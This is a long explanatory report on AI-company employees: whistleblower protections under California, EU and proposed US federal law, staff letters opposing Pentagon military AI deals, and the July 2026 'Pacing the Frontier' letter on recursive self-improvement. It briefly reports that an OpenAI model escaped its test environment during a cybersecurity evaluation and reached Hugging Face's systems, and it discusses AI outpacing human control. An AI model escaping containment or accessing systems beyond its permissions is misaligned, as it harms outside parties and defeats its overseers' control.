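Employees' contracts affect what they can disclose as much as company policies do. Anthropic said that none of its agreements contained clauses that could deter people from disclosing risks. OpenAI and Google said that theirs restricted only public disclosure and left staff free to use internal channels or go to a regulator. Meta enforced its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical book about the company, by obtaining an order that stops her from disparaging it. The Future of Life Institute cites a British member of parliament who said that she faced a $50,000 fine for every breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it.

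### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have real reasons to keep secrets. A rival could save months of work by learning how a leading model was trained. OpenAI argues that its technology matters to US national security. It forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in reports that the law protects. An employee who published a weakness in a company's security could help the attackers she was worried about. According to Transformer, executives also fear that a company would become unmanageable if staff could release anything they liked and call it whistleblowing. This worry is serious in AI because almost any technical detail bears on safety in some way.

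The Right to Warn signers accepted most of this. They asked that trade secrets be protected and that employees raise concerns through confidential channels first, once adequate ones existed. They disagreed with the companies about what should happen when those channels fail.

OpenAI's policy relies on the difference between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. This distinction is easy to apply to a complaint about a bullying manager, but much harder to apply when an employee believes a model is unsafe and her only evidence is an unpublished test result. A regulator with technical staff could read such evidence without publishing it. That would meet most of the companies' objections, but it would not satisfy a whistleblower who thinks the regulator is ignoring her.

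### Testing the law on one engineer

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues, who work with AIWI, find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco maintained test servers and was not on the safety team. She thought the isolation was too weak but knew of no law that set a minimum standard for it. OpenAI's policy would still have covered her, because it applies to credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. If the company had punished her anyway, she would have needed a law to protect her.

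California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

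A colleague on the safety team would qualify, but he would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company might well not meet that threshold. He can also report a breach of SB 53. The law protects him if he goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not if he goes to a newspaper. The largest developers must also give such employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

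The engineer may still be protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI promised stronger isolation in its framework than she saw on her servers, she could report a suspected breach of SB 53, and the general law would protect her even though the special whistleblower law does not. Before saying anything, she should read the framework closely and talk to a lawyer, because she could not rely on this protection if the framework was vague about isolation.

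Most states protect only employees who report illegal acts, but New York's general whistleblower law also covers an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The directive covers employees in any job, contractors, former staff and job applicants, a far wider group than SB 53 covers. To be protected, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. People can also go straight to the authorities. The EU opened a secure reporting tool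 for AI in November 2025.

If the engineer worked in Dublin, her job title would not matter. She would still need to point to a breach of EU law, but this would be easier than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to secure their systems. Weak isolation could count as a breach. The directive would not cover a lawful practice, however dangerous she thought it. It would protect her for going to the press only in limited cases, for example if the authorities had failed to act on her report or the public was in imminent danger.

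The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers goes a little further on openness. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find, for instance by publishing it.

### The bill in Congress

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover the San Francisco engineer most directly. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has applied this standard to government workers for decades, and that courts have not required workers to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, and an employee who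 won could recover double her lost pay. Unlike the SEC's programme, it offers no reward for reporting.

The wording may not clearly cover less familiar dangers. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a public-health standard might not clearly cover dangers such as an AI system's growing power to persuade people. An engineer worried about weak isolation has a more concrete case.

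Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, introduced in May 2025, is not yet law. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that it was still pending on 5 November 2026, after he tried in late September to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent. In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still proposing language for the final version of that bill at the start of December. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends in early January, their supporters will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer chair the committee that handles the bill, though Coons's support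 suggests that it could survive the change.

Congress could also weaken California's protections. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. It is debatable whether the bill would remove SB 53's protection for employees, because that protection is part of the state's labour code and deals with how companies treat staff. The draft also has its own whistleblower protections. Trahan has since been rewriting a companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Congress had passed neither bill by 1 December, and SB 53 still applied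 in full.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A stock-market listing such as Anthropic's gives employees one more law to use. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, protects any employee of a listed company who reports suspected fraud against shareholders to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. Suppose a listed AI company told investors that it isolated every dangerous test, and an engineer outside the safety team knew that it didn't. She could report the statement as possible fraud even if the weak isolation was legal. If the company had made no such claim to investors, the Act would probably not help her.

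A stock market listing also weakens the threat that OpenAI once used against departing staff. Employees of a private company need its permission to join a tender offer, but holders of listed shares can sell them on the exchange once any initial waiting period is over, even if they are former employees who have criticised the company.

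## February 2026: Google and OpenAI staff on military use

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already worked for the military but did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop these limits. He threatened that if it refused, he would either force it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, or label it a "supply chain risk", which would push military contractors to cut ties with it.

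The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. On Thursday 26 February, as Anthropic confirmed that it would not give way, employees of both companies were signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to continue refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

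### Who signed, and how

The letter had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by Thursday evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. By a Monday morning in early March, it had 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) gives a total of nearly 900 by 10 March, without a breakdown by company.

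The signers were a small share of both workforces. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, so the 691 Google signers made up about 0.35 per cent. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 96 signers made up at least about 1 per cent. The share among Alphabet's AI researchers was probably higher, because the company's headcount includes salespeople and lawyers.

Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted just over 450 signers at the time, about half of whom withheld their names. The organisers had checked that every signer was a current employee. Without that check, anyone could have inflated the total with fake anonymous signatures. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. This meant that neither employer had power over the people who held the full list,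 but readers had to trust the organisers' checks.

The demand was narrow enough that a pacifist and an employee happy to sell logistics software to the Pentagon could both sign. The word "continue" also made signing look like support for management's current position. The 2018 Project Maven petition, by contrast, had asked Google to abandon a contract it already held.

### "None of us know where the others stand"

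The letter's signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that its rival would give in. They argued that this pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose Google values holding the limits together with OpenAI at 3, signing the Pentagon's contract at 2, and refusing alone while OpenAI takes the business at 0. Google then does best to refuse if it thinks OpenAI is more than two-thirds likely to refuse, and to sign if it thinks the chance is lower. OpenAI faces the same choice, so both might sign even though both would prefer to refuse together. Reliable information about what the other company plans to do could prevent that.

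A Google engineer who sees a public count of 96 verified signatures from OpenAI learns that she has allies there, and the signers know that she can see their signatures. Their support is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. A public count can also correct pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that few others do.

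But the signatories were employees, and executives decide which contracts to sign. The number of signatures gave OpenAI's leaders some evidence about Google's staff, but much less about what Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would do. A company that wants the contract more than it wants the limits also has no reason to refuse just because its rival will. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed earlier that week to supply its models for classified work, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if Google and OpenAI had both refused.

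Signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to act if the leaders ignore it. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that even if several senior employees agreed to resign together, the company could offer some of them large retention bonuses, none would know how committed the others were, and the group would fall apart.

### OpenAI signs within a day

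On the Friday, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Nolan describes OpenAI as "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected". OpenAI claimed its contract protected the same two limits, but some outside analysts found wide loopholes in the language, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". So whether OpenAI went against the letter depends on how much the contract really restricts.

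An alignment researcher and a research scientist at OpenAI publicly criticised the deal, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

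OpenAI's signature count almost stopped growing after the deal. WrittenlyHub reports 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI on Saturday 28 February. By the Monday count, Google had 118 more and OpenAI only three more. OpenAI's employees may have seen little point in asking their leaders to refuse a deal already made. Others may have believed Altman's assurance about the red lines, or everyone inclined to sign may already have done so.

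### The court filing

After the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued on 9 March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, signing in a personal capacity, supported their competitor with an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. One signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who was Timnit Gebru's superior during the 2020 dispute. Turner says that 18 of the signers came from Google DeepMind and that he recruited eight of them. Google did not file a brief, though Microsoft did.

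Judge Rita Lin blocked most of the government's measures later in March and ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal. In her March order, she mentioned that many outside filings had described harm to the public interest, including to open discussion of AI safety. The employees' brief was only one of these filings, but it may have helped. The August ruling did not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, which said by September that it had stopped using the company's products.

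### Google signs two months later

At Google, Turner had also written a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two red lines. He reports that about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. Its drafters wanted to oppose warrantless surveillance of people in any country, but limited the request to Americans to improve their chances. Turner now regrets this because he thinks it conceded too much before the negotiation began.

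He thought Google could ignore a hundred engineers but could hardly risk losing Dean, who co-leads its Gemini models and had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. So he wrote a 25-page proposal for Dean to take to Pichai. The proposal allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis. It required human control over each use of force, barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation, and set up a review body of senior staff under the chief scientist. A yearly report to AI employees would have disclosed any decision to override the review body.

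Turner met Dean in March, and in April he sent the proposal to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff. Turner said they never gave him an assessment of it. Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, a much broader demand than the one in February. Turner signed although he thought the demand drew the line in the wrong place. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed under their own names, according to IBTimes UK. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the request.

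The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Google must also help adjust the model's safety settings when the government asks. Turner considers the limits non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's. He infers from these limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but an outsider cannot know what Dean said to Pichai in private.

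### Resignations and a union at DeepMind

Turner left over the agreement. When he wrote his account in the summer, he knew of only one other person who had done so, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Mayrhofer's statement supplied the headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October, the BBC spoke to several DeepMind employees who had recently resigned or were in the process of leaving (quoted in Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

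Sofia Liguori was among those who left in October. She had stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She told Biddle that she also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, and her farewell letter called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea". A count of resignations over the Pentagon deal would include her, but the two limits that the February letter asked for would probably not have satisfied her.

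Some of DeepMind's British staff turned to a union instead. In April, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, which would give the union a formal right to represent staff in dealings with the company. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise it jointly with another union, Unite, for about 1,000 employees. They wanted Google to:

- stop supplying AI to the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military;
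- restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- create an independent ethics body;
- let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

They also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini.

Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that 98 per cent of those voting backed the bid. Only existing union members could vote, and people who join a union during a dispute over military contracts are likely to oppose those contracts. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise" among its staff as a whole.

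The two sides met several times without agreeing. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. They asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. John Chadfield, a union officer, complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one.

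A union ballot would include employees who signed none of the letters, but it would measure support for a union, not opposition to the Pentagon deal. An engineer might vote for a union because of her pay, or vote against one even though she strongly opposes the deal.

### The case for military work

Hassabis defends the policy change by arguing that the world has become more dangerous. "We can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out," he said in an interview that Turner quotes, and he concluded that Google needs to work with governments. He also doubts that a company can set good, clear limits years in advance. He thinks people who earn trust inside Google can influence decisions when a real safety problem arises.

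Altman said it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. On this view, elected governments should decide how a country defends itself, and a supplier that adds conditions beyond the law is claiming authority nobody gave it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, presented the agreements as the technology industry's statement of support for the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". Google said it was "proud" to support national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

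Turner accepts that governments need AI for defence, but argues that Google could have supplied it on restricted terms. He says the April contract shows how little influence the people involved in the discussions had. He also expects that Google won't be able to see how the military uses its models on isolated classified networks. If so, Google could not check whether anyone was respecting the limits, and specialists might not be watching the models for signs of deception.

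The public defence of the contracts has come mostly from executives. That is weak evidence of what other staff think, because employees who approved had little reason to write a letter asking for what their employers were already doing.

### What the protests changed

The February letter failed in its main aim. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War the day after the letter appeared, and Google signed one two months later. On 1 May the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

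The letter might still have affected the terms. Altman promised his staff the same two red lines as Anthropic the day after it appeared, and OpenAI claimed that its contract protected them. But Anthropic's refusal had already made those limits well known, and Altman may have intended to ask for them anyway. Drafts of the contract from before and after 26 February would help settle the question, but OpenAI has not published any.

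Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The staff letter could not have prompted the withdrawal, because Google told the government of its decision on 11 February, about two weeks before the letter existed.

There is better evidence that the court filing had an effect. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage that Turner quotes, that Google employees' part in the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company. Those officials remembered that Google had dropped Project Maven and feared it might back out again. The source was an anonymous former official, and Turner, who claims some of the credit, had an interest in believing the report. If the report is right, the brief worried the Pentagon with only some 30 signers, while nobody has shown that the letter had that effect with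 nearly 900. The doubts did not last, since the Pentagon signed with Google six weeks later.

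## July 2026: the Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the US government. They asked nothing of their employers, whereas in February employees of Google and OpenAI had asked their leaders to refuse a customer's demands. Anthropic's chief executive also signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. About 70 times as many people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it as had signed a much blunter statement nine months earlier.

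### What the signers asked for

The signers were worried about AI systems taking over the design and training of their own successors, with each generation building the next faster than people could, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Pacing the Frontier (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might need to slow development to gain time, but no company or country wants to do so while its rivals continue, and the world has no tools for coordinating a slowdown.

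"Pacing the Frontier" made one request, that the US government support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not call for an immediate slowdown or say when one should happen, so an employee who thought AI was moving at the right speed could sign if she wanted the option of slowing it later.

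Some press coverage missed this distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". He was right about the letter, but a few signers wrote in their published comments that they wanted a slowdown soon.

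The signers did not specify what the tools would be. Some experts compare the idea to nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits because it can check that the other is complying. Checking is harder with AI because a company can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions research suggesting that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if its operator reports enough information. An inspector might use this to test whether a company had run the computation it declared.

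### The organisers, OpenAI and the endorsements

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to a Reuters report published by Allwork.Space, *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). Encode calls itself "a small advocacy team" and campaigns for AI laws. The organisers of the February letter, by contrast, had said they had no ties to any advocacy group.

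OpenAI also helped word the letter, though it is unclear whether this means the company or some of its staff. The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI itself helped shape the language. The difference matters because researchers who help write a letter in their own time are speaking for themselves, but if the company's policy staff edited it, the letter was partly OpenAI's lobbying with employees' names attached.

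OpenAI cautiously endorsed the petition, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might be advancing so fast that the world would need to pace it. The company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to research it published in June, when it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

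The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Altman did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly took the other side on the day the letter appeared. He complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told The New York Times that controlling the technology tightly would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

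### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signers on the day it came out and 1,224 the next day. The count was 1,324 in early August, according to a post by the software developer Simon Willison, and later reached 1,386. More than four-fifths of the signers had joined by the end of the first day, so news coverage of the launch can explain few of the signatures. By contrast, nearly a third of the signers at OpenAI in 2023 joined after the press reported that most of their colleagues had signed.

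*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's saved copy of the launch-day list, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, each with an employer. A few of the named signers appear under pseudonyms, including roon, the OpenAI employee who had criticised the board in 2023. He says that he signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Of these, anonymous | Company's public position |
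| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | Endorsed the letter; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | Endorsed the letter; chief executive did not sign |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | No immediate response |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | No comment; chief executive argued against tight controls |
| Others | 18 | 3 | |

That evening Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, calculated the share of each company's staff that had signed, and Mowshowitz reprints his figures. He searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the count by the number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic (9.8 per cent), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google and DeepMind (1.9 per cent). The combined share was about 4 per cent.

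Trask's counts of signers are slightly higher than those in the saved list. More people may have signed during the evening, or his search may have picked up comments that mentioned a company by name. The difference hardly matters, since the saved list gives 9.6 per cent for Anthropic instead of 9.8. The numbers of employees affect the percentages much more.

Google's share is the least reliable. The figure of 10,219 seems to count only DeepMind's employees, but the signers came from all over Google and include a security officer for its cloud business. If only half of the 199 signers worked at DeepMind, about 1 per cent of its employees signed. All 199 make up about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's whole workforce.

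For Anthropic and OpenAI, it is debatable whether salespeople and recruiters should count. They should in a measure of how the workforce feels, but a measure of what the people who build the models think should include only researchers and engineers. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of Anthropic's employees did technical work and 450 of them signed, the share of technical staff who signed would be 22.5 per cent, more than double Trask's figure. The list doesn't give enough information to calculate the real share, because many signers gave no job title. Those who did include engineers who train Claude, recruiters, an account executive and, at OpenAI, a lawyer.

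Signers from Google were about twice as likely to withhold their names as signers from OpenAI. OpenAI had backed the letter and Google had not, which could explain the difference, but the figures for Meta and Anthropic fit this explanation poorly. Meta's signers were no more likely than OpenAI's to withhold their names, even though Meta's chief executive disagreed with them. Anthropic's signers were more likely to do so than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed. Meta had only 62 signers, so its figure could easily be due to chance, and nervous employees there may not have signed at all. People also have reasons for anonymity unrelated to their employer, such as wanting to avoid online abuse.

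Employees apparently found this letter safer to sign than two earlier ones. Twenty-four per cent of its signers were anonymous, compared with about half of those counted in one report on the February letter and all four of the current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024.

### From 15 signers to more than 1,000

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and strong public support. The institute counts six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signers, none of them in the companies' leadership, and found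 nobody from Meta.

Nine months later, 1,054 people from those companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. Opinion inside the companies may have changed a good deal in that time, but the two requests were so different that the number of signers could have risen sharply even if opinion had not changed at all.

The signers' comments are good evidence that the milder request attracted people. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, wrote that trying to pace AI "could do more harm than good if done without proper care", and that he signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. None of the three would have had much reason to sign a call for prohibition. Other signers might have signed such a call too. Micah Carroll, who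 works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development" might be needed in the near future.

Employers' approval probably helped as well. At OpenAI, 96 people signed in February, when the signers wanted their leaders to turn down a contract, and 330 signed in July with the company's support. At Google, the number of signers fell from 691 to 191, but Google's staff had been organising against military work since 2018, so they may have cared more about that subject.

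Approval explains less about why a much larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI. By Trask's headcounts, Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign in July, and nearly three times as likely in October, when no leader of either company signed. The October figures rest on ten people and on headcounts from the wrong year, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has always attracted people who worry about AI risk, who would probably have signed in larger numbers whatever Amodei did. Approval wasn't essential either, since 62 people at Meta signed without it.

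*Pacing the Frontier* also differed in that it sought signatures from employees of AI companies in particular, and it had more than a thousand of them by launch day. The October statement was open to public figures and scientists of all kinds, so an employee who did not sign it may have disagreed with it, or may never have been asked by a colleague.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, a week before the letter came out. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026), citing nine people, reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too quickly. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the incident "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment on the letter.

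However, few of the other comments mention it. More of them describe how quickly the signers' own work was changing. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of that work themselves every month. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year earlier and now left it to Claude. If these two are typical, the year's technical progress mattered more to the signers than the July incident. But OpenAI's staff had good reason not to publicly bring up an incident that embarrassed their employer.

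The dates of the signatures would help separate these explanations. If most signatories had signed before 21 July, the break-in could not have been their reason. A sudden rise in signatures, mainly at Anthropic, after Amodei's name appeared on the list would suggest that his approval mattered.

### Did the letter understate the danger?

Mowshowitz, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was masterly. He thought the letter could not have been made stronger without losing signers, or attracted more signers without being weakened. He credited this to three choices. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, and they wrote "pace" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown". They also did not spell out how bad the worst outcome could be, so that people with quite different fears could agree on the next step.

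Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its clear statement about automated research. But he objected to the opening, in which the signers say that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He argued that engineers who thought a bridge had even a small chance of collapsing would close it, rather than begin by praising the commutes it could offer.

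Soares objected to the phrase "emerging risks". A member of Congress would probably take it to mean incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, while some of the signers meant the end of human control over the world. Soares thought the drafters had left both readings open on purpose. Mowshowitz agreed, but defended the ambiguity. Soares also doubted that security measures or oversight could hold back self-improving machines. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but expected that far fewer people would sign a letter containing the word "stop".

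Soares and Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about tactics. Soares thinks that people who build something this dangerous owe the public a plain account of it, while Mowshowitz thinks that a thousand signatures on a mild statement will do more to make a stronger one possible. But the letter's ambiguity makes it less useful for learning what employees think. The signatures show that 1,134 people wanted the tools built, but not how many of them feared extinction and how many saw the tools as a sensible precaution.

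### Critics who saw company interest

Other critics thought the companies were asking the government to solve a problem they had created themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote in a remark quoted by The Next Web, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to a less careful rival. This argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one, since OpenAI had just paused some training by itself after the break-in.

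The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers wanted an international effort for this reason, but they did not explain how to get China to join one. One signer, the Google engineer Michael Thiessen, commented that he thought China wanted to work together on safety, while another, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, feared that competition between the United States and China would lead both to take terrible risks.

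Some also suspect that large companies favor rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, though The Next Web calls this a charge, not a proven motive. Some signers shared the worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as "a bit conflicted" because he opposed letting companies shape regulation for their own benefit. Employees also have money at stake, as they did in 2023. Rules that kept out newcomers could raise the value of their shares, but a real slowdown could lower it, so it's hard to say whether self-interest would have pushed them toward signing or away from it.

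### When the chief executive signs too

Anthropic had asked for much the same thing in June, so its employees who signed were not necessarily dissenting. But some signers used their comments to criticise the industry or their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Only 70 of the 1,134 signers had left a comment by launch day, and the rest gave no such detail.

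Amodei's signature also gave his employees a possible reason to sign that had nothing to do with AI, which was to please him. Some evidence suggests that this pressure was not strong. About nine in ten of Anthropic's employees had not signed by the end of launch day, so anyone who held back was in the majority, unlike the 23 who held back at OpenAI in 2023. The pressure may have been greater in small teams where everybody else had signed.

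The 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic probably meant what they signed, since anyone trying to win favor with management would have given their name. A named signature from Meta is also stronger evidence of sincere support than one from Anthropic, because the 51 named signers at Meta signed while their chief executive was arguing the other side. They did have some protection, because Meta's chief scientist had also signed.

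Executive signatures make the letter weak evidence of employee dissent, but they may have made it more useful in Washington. A reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would work, because employees' open letters succeed by putting pressure on management, as at OpenAI in 2023, and this one was aimed at a government wary of international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that policymakers know they cannot judge the technology themselves, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act. A chief executive's signature is more useful for that purpose than an engineer's.

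John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. It could establish that knowledge across companies more easily than the February letter could, because its signers included people with some say over what their companies do. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for more. He thought coordination would become possible once everyone at the various companies, and in China, saw that all the others also wanted to slow down. The letter could not show that, because its signers had agreed only that somebody should build the tools. Both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit his company in protest six weeks later, signed it.

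## September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation and the statements that followed

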